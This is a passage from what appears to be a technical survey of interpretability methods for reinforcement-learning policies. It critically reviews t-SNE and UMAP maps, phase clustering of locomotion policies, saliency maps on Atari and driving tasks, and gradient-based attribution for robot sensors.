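An early application outside games kept the Atari set-up almost intact. In *ARCADES*, Brenon, Portet and Vacher (2018) trained a deep Q-network to respond to spoken commands in a flat with 81 sensors. "Turn on the light" can refer to several lamps, and the right one depends on the circumstances. Their program draws the sensor readings and the command as icons on a floor plan, and the network uses this picture to choose one of 33 actions. A resident can check the same picture to see what the system has detected.

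Brenon and colleagues fed pictures to the trained network and mapped its activations with t-SNE, colouring the points by attributes from the dataset's annotations. After the last image-processing layer, the points formed coherent groups by spoken command and by the resident's location, but not by the resident's activity, such as cooking or cleaning. In a layer closer to the output, the points partly grouped by the expected type of action and the room, among many cases where the right action was to do nothing.

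Other experiments support the result for command and location. When Brenon and colleagues cut off the speech recognition, the network's correct-classification score fell from near 100 to about 20 per cent, compared with about 3 for random choice. Removing the kitchen's motion sensors also hurt performance until the network adapted. These experiments are better evidence than a patch of colour on a map because they show how the decisions change when the information is missing.

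Brenon and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't use activity, but the map is weak evidence for this. The layer has 4,096 activations, and a flat map can't display every distinction among them. Activity can also determine the right answer. In their annotated data, when someone who is cooking asks for light in the kitchen, the correct choice is the lamp above the sink. The network made no errors on its synthetic test data, so if those data included such cases, it must have used something closely related to activity, even though the map shows no group for it.

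### What a map can hide or invent

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, cite earlier evidence that t-SNE can miss clear clusters in real data. Their main result is a proof that t-SNE can also make the opposite mistake, showing well-separated clusters when the separation in the data is arbitrarily slight.

The formula for $p_{j|i}$ shows why. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. For example, if points lie 1 unit apart within a cluster and 10 units apart between clusters, the squared distances are 1 and 100. If we add 9,900 to both, the distances become 99.5 and 100. The clusters have practically vanished, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same maps. Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for a real set of 2,638 cells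 from a genetics experiment, and the maps of the real and impostor data were hard to tell apart.

This construction preserves the order of the distances, so each state keeps its nearest neighbours. The map can therefore show correctly which states are most alike without showing how different the groups are. For policies, this may matter most when a cluster looks like a separate mode of behaviour, because the underlying change could be gradual.

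Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE can't show one point as very far from all the others. In their experiments, t-SNE often absorbed distant outliers into the main clusters. An engineer looking for the one moment when a robot behaved bizarrely may therefore find it plotted among ordinary steps.

The distances between clusters on a t-SNE map are also often unfaithful to the original data. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and found that people often use these maps to study how clusters relate to each other despite this problem. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found this habit to be common. UMAP, a faster-growing alternative to t-SNE in robotics work, has the same weakness.

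Clustering the map instead of the original data, as the SAMDP does, makes the problem worse because any distortion in the map carries over into the clusters. Zahavy and colleagues tried clustering the activations directly but preferred the map coordinates because they were fast and gave good results. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) proposes finding the clusters first and drawing the map afterwards.

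### The phases of a simulated run

Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, applied the idea to a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that moves in a vertical plane. The policy receives 17 numbers rather than screen images: the height and pitch of the body, six joint angles, the rates at which these eight values change, and the body's forward speed. It outputs six joint torques. Human and animal gaits have repeated phases, such as stance, when a foot is on the ground, and swing, when it is in the air. Yasui and colleagues wanted to know whether the learned run has phases too.

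They recorded five runs of 1,000 steps each and placed the states on a flat map with UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). UMAP links each state to its nearest neighbours, in this case 15, and gives each link the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(s_i,s_j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from state $i$ to its nearest neighbour. It then lays the network of links out on the page so that strongly linked states stay together. Adding a fixed amount to every distance raises $\rho_i$ equally and leaves the weights unchanged, so UMAP is as blind to that change as t-SNE is to the one above.

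Next comes hierarchical clustering. Every point starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the pair whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. It can stop at any number of clusters $K$, and Yasui and colleagues tried every value from 2 to 20. They kept the one with the lowest conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next cluster is when the present one is known:

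$$H_c = \sum_i w_i \sum_j P_{ij}\log\frac{1}{P_{ij}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of all steps that fall in cluster $i$, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of those steps that lead to cluster $j$. The entropy is zero if each cluster always leads to the same next cluster.

The minimum was at ten clusters, which Yasui and colleagues treat as phases and number from 0 to 9. The robot is in the air in phase 0, lands on its front leg in phase 1, draws in the rear leg in phases 2 and 3, leans back in phase 4 and takes off again in phase 5. Most of these transitions are very regular. Of the 622 steps in phase 1, 610 led to phase 2, so phase 1 has an entropy of 0.11 (using natural logarithms). Phase 5 has an entropy of 0.87, because 276 of its 546 steps led back to phase 0 and 244 led to phase 6. After phase 6, the robot is leaning further back. It lands on its rear leg or both legs and has to jump again before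 it returns to phase 0.

### Which measurements matter in each phase

To connect the phases with the robot's measurements, Yasui and colleagues fitted a simple model to the policy's actions in each phase. It is an explainable boosting machine, which writes each torque as a sum:

$$a = b + \sum_i f_i(s_i)$$

Each $f_i$ is a curve that depends on one measurement, and $b$ is a constant. A reader can plot each curve to see how much its measurement contributes. In phase 0, when the robot is in the air, the height and vertical speed of the body had a strong influence, along with the thigh angles, which makes sense for a robot that is about to land.

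The models reproduced 61 to 90 per cent of the variation in the torques. The lowest figure was for phase 1, when the front leg hits the ground. Yasui and colleagues attribute this to the sharp forces at impact and argue that the model can still identify the important measurements without matching the torques exactly.

Foot height depends jointly on the hip and knee angles, as in the earlier example of the two-link leg, and a sum of separate curves for the two angles can't reproduce that dependence. If the policy reacts to foot height at landing, the additive model will misrepresent that reaction in the phase where it matters most. A model that fits better might still rank the measurements the same way, but we can't tell from the additive model alone.

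Phase 5 can lead to either phase 0 or phase 6, and Yasui and colleagues fitted a separate model to the steps that led to each. The body's pitching speed contributed noticeably more to the torques before phase 6. They infer that the policy switches between the two paths according to this speed. An average over the whole run would probably have hidden the difference, which is a good argument for dividing the run into phases.

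The recordings can't establish that, because a robot already rotating fast may end up in phase 6 whatever torques the policy applies. One could test this in the simulator by restoring a state from phase 5 and changing only the pitching speed the policy receives, not the body's real motion. If the robot then went to the other phase, the policy's response to that input would be at least part of the cause.

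### When staying put looks predictable

The method did not work well on other robots. Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, attribute part of the problem to conditional entropy, which counts remaining in a phase as a transition. Suppose a program divides a run into two clusters and the robot spends 100 steps in each before moving to the other. In either cluster, the robot stays on 99 per cent of steps and leaves on 1 per cent, so the entropy is only 0.06. That is a better (lower) score than the 0.11 for HalfCheetah's tidy landing phase, even if each cluster combines several different movements.

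Their replacement, external concentration, gives credit only for leaving a phase:

$$C_{\text{ext}} = \sum_i w_i\,(1-P_{ii})\,\max_{j\neq i}P_{ij}$$

The symbols are the same as in the entropy formula, so $P_{ii}$ is the probability of staying in phase $i$ for another step. The two-cluster example scores 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. To stop the number of phases from growing without limit, Yasui and colleagues rescale both $C_{\text{ext}}$ and $K$ to between 0 and 1 and choose the $K$ for which the rescaled $C_{\text{ext}}$ exceeds the rescaled $K$ by the most.

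They also changed the points they cluster, which now combine the state, the action, the next state and the next action, so that similar postures that lead to different movements can end up in different phases. The table gives averages over ten random seeds for HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2D and Ant, a four-legged robot with 105 observations.

| | Phases, old method | Phases, new method | External concentration, old | External concentration, new |
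|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.0 | 10.3 | 0.174 | 0.462 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.775 | 0.846 |
| Walker2D | 6.3 | 12.3 | 0.007 | 0.023 |

The score rises for all three robots, but I would not read all of this as more regular behaviour.

The new method uses external concentration to choose the number of phases, so a higher score is partly a result of its design. Each point now also contains the next state, which makes the next cluster easier to predict.

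Dividing a stride into more phases also raises the score. If a phase lasts $m$ steps on average and always leads to the same successor, both factors in the formula equal $1/m$ and the phase scores $1/m^2$. With twice as many phases in the same stride, each would last half as long and score four times as much. By this reasoning, the extra phases alone would multiply Walker2D's score by about 3.8 and Ant's by 2.9, while the actual increases were 3.3 and 2.7 times. HalfCheetah is better evidence for the new method because its number of phases hardly changed. Most of its gain came from the richer points, which raised the score to 0.834 even with the old entropy criterion.

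### Why Walker2D scores almost zero

The score of 0.023, on a scale that goes up to 1, may be low largely because of the simulator's time step, rather than because the method failed to find any order. By default, a policy acts every 0.008 seconds in Walker2D and every 0.05 seconds in HalfCheetah, according to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* and *Half Cheetah* pages. A phase that lasts 0.054 seconds therefore takes up nearly seven steps in Walker2D and about one in HalfCheetah. Even if the same phase always followed it, it would score about 0.02 in Walker2D and 0.86 in HalfCheetah, which is close to what Yasui and colleagues measured.

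The near-zero value therefore doesn't show whether Walker2D's gait is orderly or disordered. Yasui and colleagues report that the finer phases revealed more complicated destinations, and the spread between seeds (0.025) was as large as the average. A fairer comparison would divide the probability of the most common exit by the probability of leaving the phase. This gives the share of exits that go to the most common destination, regardless of how long the robot stays in a phase.

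The pictures of Walker2D are easier to interpret than its score. In every phase, the robot drags one nearly rigid leg while the other pulls in, kicks out and lands. An engineer would want to know this, but could also have learned it from a video.

### Behaviour or internal representation

Both locomotion papers describe phases as something the policy has acquired internally, but their maps contain recorded states and actions, not activations. The maps show that the movement produced by the robot and its policy together has phases, but not whether anything inside the network represents those phases.

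A much simpler controller shows why the difference matters. In *Minimal implementation to solve the HalfCheetah env using open-loop oscillators*, the programmer araffin makes the same robot run without a policy network, using rhythmic signals that ignore its sensors. The robot's states would still repeat with each stride, so clustering them should again produce a cycle of phases.

Work on Atari had already distinguished maps of a network's activations from maps of its behaviour. In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) point out that every network learns its own representation, so a map of activations applies to only one network. To compare networks, they instead mapped the console's memory, which has the same format whichever network is playing. In *Seaquest*, the map showed that two training algorithms had led to similar, mediocre play, while agents trained with a third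 visited different parts of the game. The locomotion maps also show behaviour, so they are suitable for comparing what two controllers make a robot do.

Finding phases inside the network would require recording its activations and testing whether they carry information about the phase beyond what the current measurements provide. Clusters of activations alone would not be enough, because even an untrained network tends to produce similar activations for similar inputs. For the same reason, an untrained network would be a useful comparison for Zahavy and colleagues' maps too.

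### Naming the clusters

Locomotion suits this method unusually well because biomechanics already has names for the phases of a gait, such as stance and swing, and anyone can look at a rendered robot and see that its front foot has just landed. The motion also repeats several times a second, so a few thousand steps contain hundreds of examples of each phase. Yasui and colleagues leave non-periodic or event-driven tasks for later work.

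A program could group a cooling plant's sensor readings just as easily, but the groups could not be drawn as postures. An engineer would have to go through the logs to find out what the plant was doing in each group, and some groups might not match anything operators have a name for. Doctors face the same difficulty with the AI Clinician's numbered patient clusters.

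## Saliency maps for policies that see through cameras

Saliency maps highlight the regions of a camera image that most influence a policy's output. A person can recognise what is in those regions, such as a ball, lane marking or pedestrian, so no labelled data is needed. But viewers can misidentify what is highlighted, or identify it correctly but misunderstand why it influences the policy, and much of the research on these maps has been about catching such mistakes.

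### From gradients to blurred patches

The simplest saliency maps use gradients. For a pixel $x_i$ and an output $f$, such as the network's score for one action, the map shows $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that pixel. One backward pass through the network gives this value for every pixel. Zahavy and colleagues drew such maps for their Atari networks.

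Gradient maps take little compute but are often hard to read. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) explains that changing the pixels in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image that the game would never display. A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes, so, like the one-degree test of the robot leg's hip, it can miss an input that matters a great deal when changed by a realistic amount.

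Greydanus and colleagues instead blurred one small patch at a time. If $I$ is the image, $B$ is a blurred copy of it and $M_{ij}$ is a soft-edged spot centred on pixel $(i,j)$, the altered image is

$$I'_{ij} = (1-M_{ij})\odot I + M_{ij}\odot B$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The saliency of the patch is half the squared change in the policy's output:

$$S(i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(z_a(I)-z_a(I'_{ij})\right)^2$$

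Here $z_a$ is the network's raw score for action $a$, before it turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a network playing *Pong* gives the actions "up", "stay" and "down" scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.1 and −0.8. The squared changes are 1.00, 0.36 and 0.04, and the saliency is half their sum, 0.70. Blurring an empty corner might change the scores to 2.1, 0.5 and −1.1, for a saliency of 0.01. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel across and down, which makes 256 patches on an image of 80 by 80 pixels. Doing the same with the critic's value estimate produces a second map, which shows what affects the predicted reward.

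Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata adapted Grad-CAM in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activations of a late image-processing layer. It gives a coarser map but doesn't require blurring the input image.

### What the maps seemed to show on Atari

The *Pong* network that Greydanus and colleagues studied beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the network's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the policy was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves that always worked against this opponent. From watching it play, they had previously thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high.

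They also tested the method on a case where they knew what the maps should show. They trained networks to imitate an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen that gave away the expert's most likely move. Control networks received random pixels there. Nobody could tell the two groups apart from their play, but the maps clearly showed which networks relied on the hint. When 31 students judged which of two *Breakout* players had the more robust strategy, 35.5 per cent chose the control network from video alone and 58.1 per cent did after seeing the maps.

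The maps also helped explain why one network played *Ms. Pac-Man* badly. They highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts, which led Greydanus and colleagues to check the reward. It included no penalty for being caught by a ghost, so training did little to teach the network to avoid them.

### Testing the stories

The hint-pixel experiment was unusual because its answer was known. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about Atari-playing agents. Only three (7 per cent) came with any further experiment.

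Atrey and colleagues turned three such explanations into predictions and tested them with ToyBox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which experimenters can position every object. One explanation was that a *Breakout* policy aims at the tunnel through the bricks, because the tunnel lights up on the map. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When they moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer when it was on the left and brighter when it was on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.

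In the maze game *Amidar*, the displayed score was often as salient as the player, which could mean that the policy used the score to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The policy earned less reward, with the loss depending on the change, but the score's saliency over time stayed almost the same. The experiment confirmed that the score mattered, but the saliency map was almost no help in predicting when the policy would fail.

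In the same game, an enemy's saliency had no meaningful relationship to its distance from the player across 1,000 frames, and moving enemies closer or further away barely changed it. People had thought that enemies became more salient as they approached the player, as one would expect if the policy had learned to avoid them.

I think the *Breakout* result is less damaging to saliency maps than it looks. If the network learned to respond to missing bricks in one part of the screen, rather than to tunnels in general, its map should change when the tunnel moves. The map may have highlighted the right pixels, and the mistake may have been to interpret them as "the tunnel". Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

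### Do the maps reflect the network?

A saliency map can also be wrong about which pixels matter to the policy. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods that make maps by altering parts of the image, using 1,000 states from each of four games. The first test was a sanity check that replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change drastically.

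The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed relatively little when the output layer became random. This could happen because the formula counts changes in the scores of all actions, whether or not they affect the choice. In the *Pong* example, if blurring a patch raised all three scores by 1, the action probabilities would be unchanged, but the patch would have a saliency of 1.5, more than twice that of the ball. When Huber and colleagues measured only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

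They then tested whether the highlighted pixels affected the decision. They started with a completely covered image and uncovered about 1.2 per cent of it at a time, most salient pixels first. If a map is right, the network's output for its original action should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve.

The results depended on what covered the image. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, maps made by moving a black square over the screen scored 3.08 for the Q value when the covering was also black, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the covering was random noise, the same maps scored 0.54 and the random ones 0.85. The scores also varied so much between states that the spread was often as large as the average. No method did well on every measure. A saliency map therefore shows how sensitive the policy is to a particular kind of disturbance, which the engineer chooses by choosing the method.

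In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues tried to answer these criticisms. They added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, compared different saliency methods and checked the totals against behaviour. In *Breakout*, bricks received about 60 per cent of the saliency in two kinds of deep Q-network and about 20 per cent in policies from two other algorithms. Changing the colour of the bricks ruined the deep Q-networks' play but had little effect on the other policies. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall made no difference to any of them.

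They also applied the method to a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, which had to press whichever of four buttons matched a coloured display. The policy received both camera images and proprioception, and more of the saliency fell on proprioception. Because the buttons never moved, the policy could have memorised where to reach. When Beylier and colleagues trained policies with buttons that shifted by 10 cm, more of the saliency fell on the buttons.

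This comparison is weaker than the *Breakout* test because the new policies had learned a different task and performed badly on it, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the original task. Moving the buttons for a policy trained on fixed ones would test the memorisation explanation more directly. The method also requires information about which inputs belong to which object, which a simulator can provide but a camera can't.

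### Lane-following in Duckietown

Driving simulators provide more natural images than Atari games, and researchers can still edit the scenery. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) used Duckietown, a simulator for a small robot car. Their policy received colour images of 120 by 160 pixels and set the car's speed and steering. Its reward depended on the car staying near the centre of the right-hand lane and pointing along it.

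Instead of blurring patches, Shi and colleagues trained a second network to draw a mask $m(s)$, which gives each pixel of the image $s$ a value from 0 (hidden) to 1 (kept). Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\pi(m(s)\odot s)-\pi(s)\right\|^2+\alpha\,\|m(s)\|_1$$

The first term is small if the policy acts the same on the masked image as on the full one. The second adds up the mask's values, so it penalises keeping more of the image, and a larger $\alpha$ means a smaller mask. As Shi and colleagues increased $\alpha$, the mask shrank towards the inner sides of the lane lines and the parts nearest the car.

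The policy had trained on a single map, and Shi and colleagues tested it on ten with different routes and backgrounds. It did much worse on some of the new maps. On a left-hand bend beside grass and a lake, the mask drifted from the white edge line to the lake and grass, and the car got stuck. Shi and colleagues call this drift "attention shift".

To measure this, they marked the right edge line and the dashed centre line by hand as the features a driver should use. They then made masks with different values of $\alpha$ for the same policy and measured the share of the lines each mask kept and the share of the background it removed. On four maps, the product of these two shares accounted for 50 to 76 per cent of the variation in the masked policy's return. The share of the lines kept accounted for 27 to 55 per cent on its own.

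These results show that the car drives worse when a mask hides the lines or lets in too much background, but they don't establish that the lake caused the original policy to fail. On nine of the ten maps, the masked policy also earned more reward than the original, so the mask had changed the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Masking also has side effects because it turns hidden pixels black. For the Atari game *Tennis*, where the important feature is black, Shi and colleagues had to brighten the whole image before masking it. Repainting the lake as plain ground in the simulator would test their explanation more directly.

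### Removing a pedestrian from a real street

Researchers can move a brick in ToyBox by changing a stored coordinate, but they can't move a pedestrian in a recorded street scene that way. A comparable edit takes more work, as Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, where they remove pedestrians from recorded road scenes.

To remove a pedestrian from an image, the researchers located the person with the dataset's 3D annotations, traced the outline with one program and filled the gap with plausible background using another. For a policy that also used laser ranging, they deleted the laser points. They edited only the front camera's images, so they had to discard scenes in which another camera also showed the pedestrian. A separate detection program found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5 per cent of the edited ones. Adding patches of artificial background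 to an empty road also affected the policies, by 5 to 17 per cent as much as removing a person did.

Yang and colleagues tested six released driving policies, at least two of which were trained partly by reinforcement learning. They found 787 cases in which the route planned with a pedestrian removed from the scene would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian had been. The pedestrian's presence shifted the plan by at least half a metre and increased the clearance by at least as much in only 15 of these cases (1.9 per cent). A filter that made the scene look like night moved the plans of all six policies further than removing the pedestrian did, although the pedestrian was usually still visible.

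These figures may not describe how the policies would drive. The recorded cars were mostly standing still, so for most of the 787 cases Yang and colleagues set the policies' speed input to 4 or 8 metres per second, which may not have matched the images. Each test also stopped once the policy had produced a plan, because a recording can't show what would have happened if the car had followed it.

The edits show that a saliency map can't distinguish a policy that is avoiding a pedestrian from one that is heading towards them. One policy, SimLingo, changed its plan to pass closer to the pedestrian in 32 scenes and further away in 13. Half the squared change is large in both cases, so a saliency map would highlight the pedestrian either way. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) objects that saliency maps highlight only the most prominent factor in a driving decision, although several usually affect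 it.

A laboratory is easier to control than a street, but much harder to control than an emulator. A researcher can take a cup off the table, but must then return the robot arm, the lighting and every other object to their earlier state before repeating the trial.

### Robot arms

Simulation avoids this difficulty, and *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) uses it to examine policies for two robot arms, the Fetch and the Jaco. Dai and colleagues found that some policies seemed to respond to the blurred spot in Greydanus and colleagues' method as if it were the target that the arm had to reach, so the map showed the effect of a false target. They replaced the blur with the same patch from an average of many recorded frames, which approximates what the policy normally receives there. They report that even the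 improved maps did not always agree with numerical measurements of the policies.

Robotics papers still often use saliency maps as illustrations. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents maps from a simulated peg-in-box task as a sign that its policy can focus on the right objects against a cluttered background. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) compares designs partly by how neatly their maps surround the object and the gripper. People hope to find a neat map around the gripper, so such a map needs the same testing as the tunnel in *Breakout*.

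*See like a Robot* (2026) went further by testing its saliency map. Its policy, a vision-language-action model, receives an ordinary image and a "pointmap" that gives the 3D position of each pixel relative to the robot. The gradients were concentrated on the target object in the pointmap and more spread out in the ordinary image. Hiding the pointmap's coordinates for the object and the robot reduced success on eight simulated pick-and-place tasks from 52.9 to 42.1 per cent. The drop suggests that the policy used these coordinates, but the policy still completed most of the tasks it could do before, presumably partly by using the ordinary image.

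### Does varied training make features readable?

All these maps are easier to interpret if the network has learned to detect things that people also recognise. Researchers who trained a policy on *CoinRun*, a platform game with randomly generated levels, proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network usually develops readable features of a particular kind, such as features for whole objects, if and only if its training varies enough in that respect. A network trained on only a few levels can memorise them, using any background detail as a cue, but one trained on thousands has to detect obstacles and enemies wherever they appear.

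The *CoinRun* researchers found features in the network's activations that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To check the buzzsaw feature, they altered the network's weights to blind it to that feature. The policy then failed 12.76 per cent of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37 per cent, while other failures hardly changed. When the buzzsaws themselves were invisible, the figure was 32.20 per cent, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

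They then trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two of the researchers judged which features made sense. On average, 20 per cent of the features made sense to them with 100 training levels, 14 per cent with 1,000 and 84 per cent with 100,000. Over the same range, success on new levels rose from about 63 to 99 per cent. The judges were not told the number of levels but could sometimes guess it. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven.

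Engineers often train robots with domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's colours, lighting, objects or physics so that the policy will also work in the real world. According to the hypothesis, varying the positions and shapes of objects should encourage readable features for objects, but there is no reason to expect clearer visual features when only the friction of the table varies.

The closest thing to a test of the hypothesis on robots is an earlier study by Dai and colleagues. They compared robot arms trained with and without visual randomisation. The randomised policies coped better with visual changes and, when they had no proprioception, used a smaller set of more reliable visual cues, which fits the hypothesis. But their internal representations were also more "entangled", meaning that activations for different groups of inputs overlapped more, and some of the policies failed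 on the simulator's plain default scenery.

Neither result settles the matter, because that study did not assess whether people could name the features. No one seems to have run a direct test, which would involve training the same arm with increasing amounts of variation and asking judges to label its features without knowing how much variation was used.

### Building the map into the policy

Another approach is to give the network an attention layer, which assigns a weight to each region of the image before later layers process it. The weights themselves form a map, so there is no need to blur parts of the image or compute gradients. A region whose weight is almost zero can have hardly any influence on the action. A high weight is less informative, because it doesn't show what the later layers do with the region.

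In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) explain that image networks normally examine overlapping windows of the picture, so a single object affects several features and the map can be slightly displaced from the object. Windows that don't overlap keep the positions exact but make learning less efficient. Pham and Cangelosi therefore draw the map in a first stage without overlap and add ordinary layers after it. They tested this design on 57 Atari games.

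Large robot models already have attention layers, but their attention maps are not necessarily clear. *A³-VLA* (2026) examines two of these models, π0 and π0.5, and finds that attention is scattered over the whole image in one and stays on fixed positions in the other. After extra training to align attention with objects, the highest attention weights mostly fell on the object named in the instruction.

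Recent trials on real robots suggest that such training can improve performance. *GazeAct* (2026) recorded where people looked while they operated a robot remotely and trained a policy's attention to match. Success rose from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent, with 100 attempts per task for each version. In *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026), a policy that selects a region of the image to work from succeeded in 76.7 per cent of attempts on three tasks, compared with 48.3 per cent for the best alternative. The figures were 60 and 20 per cent under changed conditions, although special training images may account for some of the improvement. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) used a vision-language model to mark the important objects during training. Its robot lifted a carrot in seven of ten attempts with distracting objects in view, compared with one for ordinary imitation.

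Most of these robots learned from demonstrations, and a policy trained on a small set of recordings can easily pick up an irrelevant cue. Policies that learn by trial and error may benefit less. Training attention to fall on the right objects also makes the map weaker evidence, because a well-placed highlight may only show that the training worked.

A map is easier to check when people can change it. *GuidedAttention* (2026) describes a policy that marks two points in the camera image and lets a person correct them. The paper tests the policy on inserting a cup, moving a chain and folding a towel. If moving a point from the wrong cup to the right one also redirects the arm, the operator has fixed the error and confirmed that the point guides the movement.

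## Scoring numerical inputs: sensitivity and Shapley values in control

Many control policies receive a list of numbers, such as joint angles, pressures and demand forecasts, rather than camera images. An attribution method scores how much each number contributed to the action. With a saliency map, people can see when a highlight falls on a lake instead of a lane marking. Numerical inputs have no image to lay the scores over, so an incorrect ranking of the inputs looks as tidy as a correct one.

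The simplest score, the gradient, depends on the units of each input. Suppose a compressor's output falls by 10 percentage points for each extra bar of pressure and rises by 2 points for each extra cubic metre of forecast demand. Pressure ranks first. If the same sensor reports in pascals, the size of the pressure gradient shrinks to 0.0001, because a bar is 100,000 pascals, and pressure ranks last. Dividing each input by its typical range removes the units, but the ranking then depends on the range the engineer chooses.

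Most control policies also output several continuous actions at once. A walking robot with 64 inputs and 12 motors has 768 input-action pairs to score at each time step. Summing an input's 12 scores can hide its influence. If a forward tilt makes the front legs stretch and the rear legs bend by the same amount, the sum is zero. Summing the absolute values avoids this, but the total doesn't show which way the input pushed each joint.

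### Which senses a trotting robot needs

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) ranked the sensory inputs of a simulated four-legged robot by importance, then trained new policies on only the top-ranked ones. Researchers rarely test an explanation by using it to build something.

The robot, an A1 about the size of a small dog, learned to get up after a fall, to trot and to bound. Its policies received nine kinds of signal, 64 numbers in all. Four of these kinds are the body's position, linear velocity and angular velocity, and the direction of gravity relative to the body. The other five are the positions, velocities and torques of the 12 joints, the positions of the feet and their contact with the ground.

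Yu and colleagues scored the inputs with integrated gradients. This method starts from a baseline $\hat{x}$, here a list of zeros, and moves to the actual readings $x$ in 25 steps. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance the input has moved:

$$G_i=\sum_{j}\left|(x_i-\hat{x}_i)\cdot\frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25}\frac{\partial F_j\left(\hat{x}+\tfrac{k}{25}(x-\hat{x})\right)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

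Here $F_j$ is the policy's $j$-th action. Multiplying a gradient by a change in the input cancels the input's units, so angles and speeds become comparable. The absolute value stops opposite effects on different joints from cancelling.

They then subtracted the average score, dropped negative values, summed the rest over the motion and averaged the totals within each kind of signal. The score for joint positions is therefore an average per joint, not a total for all 12.

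Joint positions, the direction of gravity and the body's linear and angular velocities accounted for about 80 per cent of the total score. The most important signal changed during a movement, from the direction of gravity while a fallen robot was rolling over to joint positions while it was standing. The same four signals ranked highest when Yu and colleagues trained the robot to trot and bound on bumps of up to 3 cm, and at one, two or five strides a second.

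For each skill, they then trained a policy on a selection of these signals and compared it with a policy that received all nine kinds.

| Skill | Signals kept | Performance relative to all nine kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up | Joint positions, gravity | 94.7% |
| Trotting | Joint positions, gravity, linear velocity | 99.1% |
| Bounding | Joint positions, gravity, linear and angular velocity | 93.7% |

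Performance is the average of five measures, which for trotting and bounding include forward speed and heading. Policies trained on only the five low-ranked kinds of signal trotted at 11.7 per cent and bounded at 5.9 per cent of the full policies' forward speed. A policy with only these signals could learn to get up about as well as the others, but training succeeded much less often. The top four signals were also enough for two new gaits, pacing at 0.46 metres per second and galloping at 1.57 metres per second.

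This is useful to someone choosing sensors, who could reasonably leave out foot force sensors for gaits like these. It is weaker evidence about what the original policies relied on, because retraining shows which signals are sufficient for learning a skill. The top-ranked signals are also correlated with the others, so a new policy may get the same information from different signals.

The full and reduced policies differed in their starting poses as well as their inputs. The full policies started each training run from random poses, while the reduced ones started from poses that Yu and colleagues had designed for the skill. The designed poses may have made up for some of the missing signals, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of removing sensors.

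The ranking left out a clock signal that marks the phase of the stride, which the policies also received for trotting and bounding. When Yu and colleagues included it in the scoring, it accounted for 28 per cent of the total for trotting and 38 per cent for bounding, more than any kind of sensor. They acknowledge that foot contact may have ranked low because it is correlated with the clock. A robot without a clock, or one on mud, might rely more on sensing foot contact.

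The baseline of zeros may also affect the scores. The formula multiplies by each input's distance from zero, so a steady signal can score higher than a fluctuating one even if the policy is equally sensitive to both. For example, the gravity signal has a constant length of 1 when the robot stands level, while a joint's velocity passes through zero in every stride.

### Dividing the credit for an action

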